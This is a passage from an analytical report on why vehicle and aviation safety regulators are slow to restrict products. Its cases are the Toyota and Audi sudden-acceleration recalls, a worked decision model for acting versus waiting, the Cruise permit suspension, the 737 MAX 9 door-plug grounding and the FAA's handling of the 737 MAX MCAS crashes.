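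The mat recall came six months after the first complaints that NHTSA investigated in 2007, and the pedal recall came 30 months after them. Both were formally voluntary, though carmakers have a legal duty to recall defective vehicles and NHTSA had told Toyota what it expected. NHTSA never issued a lasting rule on brake overrides, but carmakers provided almost all the protection that such a rule would have required.

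### Audi's shift lock

Twenty-five years earlier, by early 1982, 107 owners had complained to Audi that its 5000 model accelerated on its own, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). Audi found nothing wrong with the cars, but it too suggested that a floor mat might be holding the accelerator down, and it began the first of five recalls. According to a review by Wolfgang Reinhart, an NHTSA investigator, in the proceedings of the Fourteenth International Technical Conference on Enhanced Safety of Vehicles (1994), the cars still produced a disproportionate number of new reports after the recall to stop accelerators from sticking. Accelerators did stick, but that did not cause most of the accidents. This is the best evidence in either case that accidents can continue when a recall fixes the wrong cause.

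The public also blamed the wrong cause. In November 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi whose accelerator went to the floor by itself. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP99-004* (2000), a consultant for people suing the company had drilled a hole in the transmission and injected compressed air through it, using a switch that viewers could not see. A regulator who had acted on the broadcast might have ordered a transmission redesign that would have helped nobody.

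In August 1986 Audi began fitting shift locks, which stop a driver from moving an automatic car out of "Park" without pressing the brake. A driver whose foot is already on the brake is less likely to press the accelerator by mistake. Accident reports began to fall at the end of 1986, when about a third of the cars had the device. Reinhart compared cars before and after the change and found that those without the lock had 2.8 times the accident rate of those with it. Owners may be less likely to blame the car for a crash after it has had the fix, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, Ford's Thunderbird and Cougar models showed the same pattern in NHTSA's complaint records, with 17.3 sudden-acceleration reports per 100,000 cars without shift locks and 2.9 with them.

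The official explanation came in March 1989, 31 months after the first shift locks, when NHTSA released an independent review it had ordered in October 1987. *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989) concluded that where nobody could find a fault in the car, the driver must have pressed the wrong pedal or both pedals. Part of the evidence was the success of Audi's shift lock. The device changes only what the driver does and repairs nothing in the engine or the brakes, so a fall in accidents suggested that drivers' mistakes had caused them.

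"Driver error" was also an incomplete explanation. Every car with a high complaint rate that the researchers measured had a pedal layout that made mistakes more likely, for example because the pedals were close together or felt alike. Some Audis had a fault that made the engine surge for up to two seconds, too weakly to cause a runaway but perhaps enough to startle someone. When researchers deliberately caused surges like this, one of 32 drivers in a government test pressed the accelerator by mistake, and the same mistake happened twice in a magazine's test of 130. In such a crash the surge is the trigger, the wrong pedal is a contributing cause and the layout is a design condition. An official who waited for a finding of driver error and then decided the manufacturer had nothing to fix would have been wrong, even though the finding was correct.

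Congress did not pass a law making shift locks compulsory in new cars until 2008, and it did so to stop small children from setting parked cars rolling. Forty-three years after the first recall, Belt (2025) still argues in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* that the 1989 finding is wrong.

### When waiting is worth it

The choice between acting and waiting comes down to three quantities. Let p be the chance that the system is the cause, B the harm that a restriction would prevent each month if it is, and C what the restriction costs each month. A restriction is worth having for a given month if

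p × B > C

Suppose p is 0.3, B is 10 and C is 2, in whatever unit can measure both harm and cost. Since 0.3 × 10 is 3, which is more than 2, a restriction brings an expected gain of 1 a month. Now suppose that the system will stay in use for twelve months and that a test can settle the cause after one month. The regulator has three options:

- **A permanent rule now** brings the expected gain of 1 in each of the twelve months, for a total of 12. If the system turns out to be innocent, the cost continues anyway.
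- **Waiting for the test** gains nothing in the first month. There is then a 30 per cent chance that the regulator learns the system is guilty and restricts it for the remaining eleven months, gaining 10 − 2 = 8 each month, or 88 in all. The expected total is 0.3 × 88 = 26.4.
- **A restriction now that the regulator lifts if the test clears the system** brings the gain of 1 in the first month and the same 26.4 afterwards, for a total of 27.4.

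The permanent rule does worst because the regulator cannot use the test result. The other two policies differ only in the first month, so which is better depends on whether p × B exceeds C in that month. With these numbers, they tie when p is 0.2, which is C divided by B, and waiting is better when p is lower.

| Chance that the system is the cause (p) | Permanent rule now | Wait for the test | Restrict now, lift if cleared |
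|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −12 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 70.4 | 76.4 |

The case for waiting is much stronger if regulators cannot undo their actions, as Romano fears. The last column then no longer applies, and regulators must choose between a permanent rule and waiting. Waiting is the better choice until p reaches 0.75, so a regulator who is 70 per cent sure that the system was at fault should still wait a month to find out.

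The advantage of waiting shrinks as the test gets longer. If the test takes ten months, as the Toyota study did, instead of the one month in the example, waiting is worth only 4.8 at a p of 0.3, compared with 12 for the permanent rule and 14.8 for the restriction that the regulator can lift. Waiting and the permanent rule are worth the same when the test takes seven months. The argument for establishing the cause first therefore depends on establishing it quickly, which is sometimes possible. In 1999 a lawyer asked NHTSA to reopen its study of sudden acceleration, on the theory that electrical faults in Ford's cruise control could open the throttle of a stationary car. NHTSA noticed that the 1988 to 1990 Lincoln Town Car used a design that made such a failure impossible for lack of power. If the theory were right, those cars should have had far fewer reports, but they had 15.1 per 100,000,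 compared with 13.7 for the suspected design. The agency could calculate these rates from records it already held.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The dispute is usually about the value of p. Television coverage raised estimates of it in the Audi case, and a company that hides a defect lowers them. The calculation also assumes that the system is either at fault or not, but both car cases had several real causes. A restriction that guards against more than one failure, such as a brake override, can be useful even when the suspected cause is wrong. The shift lock protected drivers before anyone had settled why they were crashing. For fixes like these, the relevant probability is that the fix will help, which can be much higher than the probability that any single explanation is true.

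Tests do not always settle the cause either. NASA's tests did not persuade the Bookout jury, and if a test wrongly clears a system, lifting the restriction brings the harm back. Restrictions also cost something to impose and to lift, in addition to their monthly cost. In the worked example the restriction beats waiting by only 1, and in the 70 per cent of cases where the system is not at fault, the regulator would have imposed and lifted it unnecessarily. If doing both costs more than about 1.4, waiting becomes the better choice. C should also include any new danger the restriction creates, for instance if people switch to something riskier. B and C often fall on different people, such as pedestrians and shareholders, so a positive total does not make the outcome fair.

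Perhaps the most serious omission is that the length of the test depends partly on the company, which often holds the data that would settle the question. The company has little reason to hurry while its product stays on sale, but it would have one if the regulator restricted the product until the evidence arrived. Many regulators, however, lack the power to restrict a product on suspicion.

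## The view that legal powers set the pace

The third view is that regulators are slow mainly because they lack the legal power to restrict a product before anyone knows the cause of a failure. On this view, regulators with that power act within days or weeks, while those that must first prove a defect act slowly. Disputes over blame may occur in either case, but they have little effect on the pace. If this is right, regulators that must prove a defect should be slow even when nobody disputes who is to blame.

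### Who holds it

Among scholars, Mashaw and Harfst came closest to this view in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), a study of two decades of NHTSA's work. Congress created the agency in 1966 mainly to write rules that would force carmakers to adopt safer technology. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing rules and was recalling defective cars instead. Mashaw and Harfst attributed the change to the legal environment, not to pressure from the car industry or a new idea of the public interest. Their later article, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describes "devastating losses" in court when opponents challenged rules before they took effect, while judges readily accepted recalls. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese discussed this account in Senate testimony and noted that the underlying research was already more than 25 years old.

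Mashaw and Harfst were explaining which tool an agency chooses. Applying their argument to the speed of regulation also requires assuming that an agency that expects to lose in court will collect more evidence before it acts.

Some officials have made a related point about their own powers. In 2016 NHTSA listed powers it lacked and might ask Congress for, including one to stop an immediate danger. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits NHTSA, has supplied the best figures on how long defect investigations take, but attributes their slowness mostly to management.

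### Permission and proof

Under a permit regime, a company needs an authority's approval to operate and must keep satisfying that authority afterwards. California regulates driverless cars this way. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a permit immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The company may ask for a hearing, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime. To get the permit back, it must show that it has corrected whatever led to the suspension, and the DMV sets no deadline for deciding.

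Aviation has a similar arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, approves each new type of airliner before it enters service. If the agency later finds that an unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators, without having to explain how the condition arose.

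American cars come under a defect regime, which starts with self-certification. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks a selection that it buys from dealers. If a car already on sale seems dangerous, the agency has to build a case:

1. Staff screen complaints and manufacturers' reports. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints from consumers, judged that 32,482 needed a closer look and opened 88 investigations.
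2. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators write to the manufacturer for data and analyse the reply.
3. In an engineering analysis, they carry out their own tests, inspections and surveys.
4. If they find a defect and the manufacturer refuses to recall the car, a panel may review the evidence before NHTSA asks for a recall.
5. NHTSA can then formally decide that the vehicle has a safety defect, meaning an unreasonable risk of a crash or of injury in one, and order a recall.

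The manufacturer can usually keep selling the car throughout. It can also recall the car at any point, and most recalls never reach the later steps. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019.

The two regimes place the burden of persuasion on different parties. By the earlier calculation, a permit authority can restrict a product while the chance that it is at fault is still modest, provided the expected harm outweighs the cost of restriction. A defect authority has to wait until that chance is high enough for its finding to survive a challenge.

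NHTSA discussed moving towards the aviation model in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, the 2016 document that listed the missing powers. A "cease-and-desist" power, which Congress would have had to grant by amending the law, would have let the agency order immediate restrictions in response to an "imminent hazard". NHTSA also raised the idea of approving automated vehicles before sale but did not endorse it. The FAA had warned it that the two industries are very different, since aviation has few manufacturers, which rarely produce an entirely new airliner. Carmakers bring out new models every year, so waiting for approval could delay production. NHTSA also had no agreed tests for most of the new functions and would at first have had to rely on engineering judgement.

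### The Cruise suspension

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

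The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident, without first settling the question of blame, which could have been argued over for a long time. The other vehicle triggered the accident, no driver could easily have avoided the first impact, and the software's decision to pull over may or may not have made the injuries worse. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covered Cruise's commercial service, the department wrote only that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" it. A companion order (California DMV, 2023) suspended the permit for driverless test cars, although no test car had been involved, because the department considered them an unreasonable risk "until the department can make a determination" about their safety.

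Cruise's conduct gave the DMV a second ground. The day after the accident, company representatives showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV found that they had not mentioned the second movement, which it learned about from another government agency. It did not receive the full footage until 13 October, halfway through the 22 days. Cruise denied withholding anything and said it had shared the full video at the start, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

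Under the permit regime, companies risked losing their permits if they left out evidence. Cruise lost its permits partly because the DMV concluded that it had done so.

NHTSA had opened an investigation the week before the suspension, covering as many as 600 Cruise vehicles, according to the Washington Examiner's *California DMV suspends Cruise’s driverless-car permit over safety concerns*. California took the driverless cars off the road, while NHTSA had begun a process whose first step is to ask the manufacturer for information. This is good evidence for the third view because both authorities were dealing with the same company and accident. But it is only one case, and NHTSA had less reason to hurry once California had acted.

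### The door plug

The 737 MAX 9 grounding of January 2024 shows how quickly an authority with this kind of power can act. It involved a manufacturing fault and no automated system, so it is not evidence of how people divide blame between humans and machines.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing out of Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The next day the FAA grounded 737 MAX 9s with such plugs until operators had inspected them. According to FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the order affected about 171 aircraft. FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) names no cause and describes the order as an "interim action". The missing plug turned up in a Portland neighbourhood a day after the order. The FAA asked for comments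 only later, when it published the order as a final rule.

The FAA also controlled when the aircraft could return. It first estimated that inspections would take four to eight hours per aircraft. It then sent Boeing's instructions back for revision and demanded data from 40 trial inspections. On 17 January the aircraft were still grounded. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA, whereas under a defect regime the authority would have had to prove its case against Boeing.

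The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, determined the official cause in June 2025, more than 17 months after the grounding. It found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the probable cause was the company's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. If the regulator had needed this finding before it could act, the aircraft would have kept flying until then, unless airlines or Boeing had grounded them voluntarily.

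### Investigating without assigning blame

The FAA could act before the cause was known partly because another agency was responsible for finding it. Under *Annex 13* (2020), ICAO's international standards for accident investigation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. They must be independent of the aviation regulator, and their work must be separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding.

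Several of the rules keep disputes from delaying safety measures. Investigators must recommend urgent preventive action at any stage, without waiting for a final report. Before publishing, they send a draft to the countries involved, including the one where the manufacturer is based, and allow 60 days for comments. Investigators can append comments they don't accept to the report, so a manufacturer's disagreement need not stop publication. If an investigation runs past 12 months, they must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident.

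Other rules encourage people to speak freely. A pilot who expects a statement to be used in a prosecution has good reason to say little, so investigators may not normally hand over cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for purposes other than the investigation. A national authority can allow disclosure if it decides that this matters more than the harm it might do to future investigations. Investigators also may not publish the names of those involved.

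However, the separation is incomplete. According to ICAO training slides, some national courts have reportedly used final reports to establish responsibility, and the slides include the question of how to prevent this. A state must reply to investigators' recommendations within 90 days, but it may reply that it will take no action. Annex 13 therefore protects the investigation of causes from the dispute over blame, but the decision to ground an aircraft remains with a regulator who may be following that dispute closely.

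### How long it takes to look for a defect

In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), the Transportation Department's Inspector General examined a random sample of 27 investigations opened in 2018 and 2019, and eight more from 2021. NHTSA missed its target times in 26 of the 27 and in seven of the eight.

| Type of investigation | Target, in days | Average days open, 2018–19 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
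|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Review of an earlier recall | 120 | 488 | none |
| Petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |

The true durations are longer than these averages because 11 of the 27 investigations and four of the eight were still open when the auditors counted. The lower figures for 2021 may not show that NHTSA had become faster, since the newer cases could not yet have been open as long.

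These figures provide a baseline for judging how much a famous dispute delays regulation. The sample included tailgates that opened on moving Ford trucks, seat belts that did not retract properly and roof panels that came off Mercedes cars. Probably few people argued in public about who was to blame for these failures, yet preliminary evaluations still took about five times as long as planned. When a disputed case at NHTSA takes two years, the dispute may therefore have added little to the delay.

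But the audit gives less support to the idea that legal powers set the pace. Staff told the auditors that they were short of resources and faced a surge in letters, that managers took time to approve documents, and that leaders needed time to word rejections of petitions tactfully. They also prioritized cooperation with manufacturers and granted them extensions. None of these reasons is a lack of legal power, although an agency that can rarely impose a restriction quickly needs cooperation more. One investigation had been open for more than three years because officials were still discussing a solution with the manufacturer. In another case, they declined to open an investigation because they assumed the manufacturer would act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall its conversation with the officials.

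More staff did not obviously help. The relevant divisions grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of new investigations each year stayed about the same.

NHTSA objected that the length of an investigation is a poor measure of how long the public goes unprotected, because the agency can secure a recall early and keep the file open to check that the repair works. The criticism is fair, and the averages above do not separate those cases from ones in which nothing had happened. NHTSA also rejected the auditors' recommendation for a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, saying it needed flexibility.

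### Powers that nobody used

The main objection to the third view is that authorities often have enough power and don't use it. According to an earlier audit reported by Automotive Fleet, NHTSA received data on a defective General Motors ignition switch as early as 2003, and in 2007 its staff decided against investigating. The recalls came in 2014. Similarly, the FAA could ground a fleet in a day, but the NTSB's door plug investigation concluded that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing correct the "repetitive and systemic" problems with how its factory handled the removal of parts, which led to the grounding.

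California's permits also did not guarantee early action. The state's Public Utilities Commission shares authority over driverless cars with the DMV. In the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco said it had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before allowing driverless service to expand, and again called for the expansion to be reversed.

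NHTSA's powers are also wider than a strict reading of the defect regime suggests, because the agency can sometimes act on a danger before it causes an accident, as the FAA does. In 2016 it issued a bulletin on how its existing recall authority applies to automated vehicles. Safety Research & Strategies' *Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the agency's example of a security flaw that gives an outsider remote access to a car's brakes or steering. NHTSA wrote that it might treat such a flaw as a defect requiring a recall even if it had not caused an accident.

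Some of this inaction had nothing to do with disputes over blame. NHTSA's staff seem to have missed the significance of the ignition switch, and stronger laws or less public dispute would not have helped them see it. But a dispute over blame can affect whether an authority uses its powers. The FAA can ground an aircraft without proof of cause, but it must believe that the danger lies in the aircraft's design and could recur in others. If officials think a pilot made a mistake, they may see no unsafe condition to correct. Similarly, a driver's error may count against a car manufacturer only if it was foreseeable. An initial explanation that blames the pilot or driver can therefore delay a regulator that has the legal power to act immediately. Human error on board was not a plausible explanation for the door plug failure.

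Supporters of the third view could reply that having a legal power is different from expecting to defend it successfully. Mashaw and Harfst make this point in their history, where NHTSA still had the authority to write rules after it had lost the confidence to use it. The reply has some merit, but it can explain away any counterexample, since any unused power can be called too weak after the fact.

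The FAA already had the power to ground aircraft when a Boeing 737 MAX first crashed, in October 2018. Pilots could be blamed for that crash, but not for the later door plug blowout.

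## Did blaming the pilots keep the Boeing 737 MAX flying?

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights a false reading from one sensor led the same software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA could have grounded the MAX in the 19 weeks between the crashes but did not.

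The fullest account of those weeks is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, accuses both Boeing and the FAA of being predisposed to blame the pilots. The FAA still acted quickly, issuing a binding order nine days after the first crash, but the order told pilots to use a procedure they already had. The question is therefore whether blaming the pilots led the FAA to choose a weak remedy and accept a long wait for a better one.

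### How MCAS worked and failed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing wanted it to feel like the older model, partly so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air.

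1. While a pilot flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted, the flight computer read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the reading passed a threshold, which varied with speed and altitude, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, for up to ten seconds. This pushed the nose down.
3. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a pair of thumb switches. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again.
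4. If the reading stayed high, the cycle continued until the pilot used two separate cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser.

A broken sensor could report a steep angle whatever the aircraft was doing, so lowering the nose did not stop MCAS from activating again. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The false reading also made one pilot's control column shake, a stall warning, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had obtained the FAA's approval in 2016 to leave it out of their manual. The bad reading was the trigger, the crew's response was a contributing cause, and the reliance on one sensor was a design condition.

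Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough to an unwanted MCAS activation. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Boeing employees noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the company could find no record of telling the FAA. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and an engineer replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

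### Nineteen weeks

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the first crash. It described the symptoms, including the nose-down movement that restarted after five seconds, and directed pilots to the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but did not mention MCAS.

The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that made much the same instructions compulsory. A draft had named MCAS, but officials removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in August 2019, later said they did so because the name appeared nowhere in the pilots' documents and might have confused a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. It listed nine possible signs of trouble without explaining the system that connected them, and it required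 no training. She added that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would have taken longer to diagnose the problem.

After airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent them a technical description of MCAS on 10 November. Most MAX pilots learned only then that the system existed. On 27 November Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software". When the discussion turned to reports that a single failure could defeat the system, he answered that the trained pilot was part of the system too. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft. The Boeing officials thought a software fix might take about six weeks.

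If a design counts the pilot as the back-up for a sensor, a crash after the sensor fails also counts as the pilot's failure. The pilot becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a design that needed a second sensor.

On 17 December 2018, Boeing presented its own review to the FAA and acknowledged that it had not repeated a key safety analysis after redesigning MCAS during flight tests. It had also treated repeated activation as no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules. According to an Inspector General's report quoted in The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, and began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019. FAA staff drafted a review of MCAS, dated 8 February, that found no breach of regulations and required no corrective action. Managers were still considering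 the draft when the second MAX crashed, and the FAA never finished it.

Meanwhile, Boeing proposed that pilots moving to the MAX need only read about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned it might not be enough. Between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

On 14 February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, and a colleague. DeFazio later said that FAA officials had described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". This is his recollection of a private meeting, but it fits what Bahrami told the committee's staff that December. They asked whether the single sensor, the missing risk assessment of the redesign and a warning light that did not work on most MAX aircraft had raised serious red flags. He said they had not, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to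 intervene.

Boeing and the FAA shared this view of the accident, but the pilots' union disputed it. An open disagreement between Boeing and the FAA might have put more pressure on the agency.

### Pilots in the risk assessment

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff completed an estimate of how many crashes the flaw would cause if Boeing never fixed it. They projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, which the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, according to The Columbian. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that the House committee believed the analysts had assumed 1 crew in 100 would fail to carry out the new directive.

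DeFazio argued that a forecast of 15 crashes should have grounded the aircraft. However, the forecast covered decades, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. To decide whether the MAX should keep flying, officials needed to know the risk before that date. A simplified calculation gives a rough idea of it. The House committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years, so the forecast implies

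15.4 crashes ÷ (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) ≈ 1 crash per 10,000 aircraft-years

An aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year. About 350 aircraft flying from December to July make about 200 aircraft-years, so the expected number of crashes before the fix is

200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02

This is a chance of about 2 per cent, which officials could have regarded as tolerable for seven months. But in this simple model an aircraft crashes only if MCAS activates wrongly and the pilots then fail to recover, so if pilots fail ten times as often, there are ten times as many crashes.

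| Crews that fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.1 | 66% |

The calculation treats every year of flying as equally dangerous and is less detailed than the FAA's method. Sources also differ on how long the fleet would last. The Columbian gives 30 to 40 years, and at 40 years the expected number of crashes before July falls to 0.016 if 1 crew in 100 fails and to 0.8 if half do. The assumed lifetime therefore affects the result far less than the assumed share of crews that fail.

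If only 1 faulty activation of the software in 100 led to a crash, the expected 0.02 crashes before July implied about two faulty activations in that time. By this reckoning, about two more crews were likely to face the emergency that had killed everyone on the Lion Air flight, and the FAA was relying on them to survive it.

The assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would have failed to save the aircraft brought blame into the calculation. If it was correct, the Lion Air pilots were exceptionally poor and a second crash was unlikely. An official who accepted the figure therefore also had to accept something close to that view of the pilots. If half of all crews would have failed, the Lion Air pilots were ordinary and the aircraft was dangerous.

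The evidence available in December 2018 did not fit a failure rate of 1 in 100 well. Indonesian investigators had reported in late November that the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that the crew on that flight had recovered. One of the two crews had therefore failed to recover. If the true rate was 1 in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts was only 2 per cent. Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had received the new instructions. The FAA could reasonably expect pilots to do better with a warning, but a 50-fold improvement was a lot to expect from a directive that did not name the system.

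Later tests by a whistleblower suggested that pilots could recover from a runaway stabiliser, but more slowly than assumed. The Senate Commerce Committee reported in 2020 that the whistleblower had tested three crews in a simulator of the older 737, which has no MCAS. All three recovered, but they took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, compared with the assumed four, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. In the real emergencies, crews also had to deal with misleading alarms, and the NTSB criticised Boeing in 2019 for leaving these out of its assumptions about reaction times.

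No record has emerged of an analyst choosing 1 in 100 because of a low opinion of the Lion Air pilots. The figure may have been a customary guess. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he reached the same figure for a different assessment by asking several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a failure, then settling on an average of their hugely varying answers. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later examined the method and recommended that the FAA collect real data on how crews perform. FAA managers refused to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the panel, so the origin of the MAX figure is still unclear.

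Under the FAA's method, a fleet risk above 0.02 requires at least an airworthiness directive. The MAX scored 15.4, about 770 times that threshold, but the FAA had issued its directive a month before this assessment. It told the press that the assessment had validated the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*. A review board in Seattle saw the analysis on 11 December. Bahrami, who already believed that the pilots would cope, said he was not familiar with the details of the analysis, so the figure probably did not persuade him to keep the MAX flying.

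### The FAA's defence

At a hearing in December 2019, Dickson defended the decision not to ground the aircraft by saying that "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. But in later written answers, he said the FAA knew after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had misled the flight computer and that MCAS had then pushed the nose down. By the time it issued the November directive, the FAA had already decided it would have to require a design change.

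The two statements are compatible if "root cause" means the official finding, which took Indonesian investigators a year. But the FAA had enough evidence to decide on a redesign within nine days, so the lack of an official finding does little to explain why the aircraft kept flying. The written answer also weakens the accusation that FAA officials overlooked the design flaw because they blamed the pilots. The officials accepted that the software needed to change and trusted pilots to manage it in the meantime.

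Boeing told FlightGlobal that its risk analysis had been consistent with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. The Inspector General broadly agreed about the process, and HSToday reported that he found the FAA's steps after the accidents in line with how it usually assessed risk. This is a better defence for the FAA than the missing root cause, because it suggests that the agency might have treated any other flaw the same way. If the method already relied on pilots, the MAX could have kept flying without any official blaming the Lion Air crew.

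Boeing's silence about the failure of one of its test pilots in the simulator probably mattered too, because an analyst who knew of the failure would have found it harder to assume that 99 crews in 100 would succeed. Bahrami's answers suggest that at least one senior official might not have changed his mind, but the FAA's engineers might have.

The best available comparison is January 2024, when the FAA grounded 737 MAX 9s after a door plug blew out in flight. The agency, its powers and the manufacturer were the same, but nobody had reason to blame the crew. However, the two earlier MAX crashes had also given the FAA reason to be more cautious, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of blame.

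There is strong evidence that blaming the pilots affected the content of the FAA's first directive, but only moderate evidence that it affected the decision to keep the MAX flying. FAA officials told committee staff that they were relying on pilots until the fix arrived. However, there is no record of officials proposing to ground the MAX after the first crash and being refused on the grounds that the pilots were at fault.

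### Three days in March

The FAA's response to the second crash drew much more criticism, although the agency grounded the fleet only three days later. On 11 March, the day after the crash, it told other regulators that it had no data to justify drawing conclusions or acting. By 12 March authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review had given no basis for grounding it.

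On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft, which were similar. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part indicating that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to work. Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m.

Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the MAX sooner because the two crashes looked similar. Wallace reported this for CNN in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, citing a 2023 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but managers never reviewed it because detailed flight data had not arrived. The FAA had earlier told FlightGlobal that an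 assessment completed on 12 March supported the grounding. If this was the same analysis, the two accounts conflict on whether it was finished.

Managers had some reason to hesitate. The audit, as quoted by AVweb, found that the first raw data from Ethiopia were too imprecise to compare with the Lion Air records, and that early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested MCAS might not be involved. Officials were arguing about whether the two crashes had a common cause, and blaming the Ethiopian pilots does not seem to have played much part.

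China's regulator grounded the MAX before the FAA did, after the same accident and with less technical information, so differences in caution must explain part of the difference in timing. Chinese officials also had less to lose by grounding an American aircraft. The comparison doesn't help explain the previous 19 weeks, because China and every other country also kept the MAX flying after the first crash. Regulators normally rely on the authority that certified an aircraft to judge its design, so the FAA's confidence in pilots may have affected airlines and passengers far outside the United States.

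The three days also exposed far fewer people to danger than the 19 weeks between the crashes. Even if half of all crews would have failed, the simplified model gives about 0.003 expected crashes for the 74 MAX aircraft at U.S. airlines over the three days, compared with about 0.6 for the worldwide fleet over the 19 weeks. The FAA's decision in the autumn and winter was slower and much more dangerous, and few people outside the industry were watching.

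### The repair, the law and the criminal case

The FAA (2020) let the MAX return to service on 18 November 2020, nearly 25 months after the first crash. The new rules required software to prevent faulty activations of MCAS. Most of the 20 months the plane was grounded had little to do with blame. Boeing and the FAA found new faults during the repair, including flight computers that failed to start properly after a software update and electrical wires that ran too close together. Boeing asked to leave the wires where they were, and the FAA refused.

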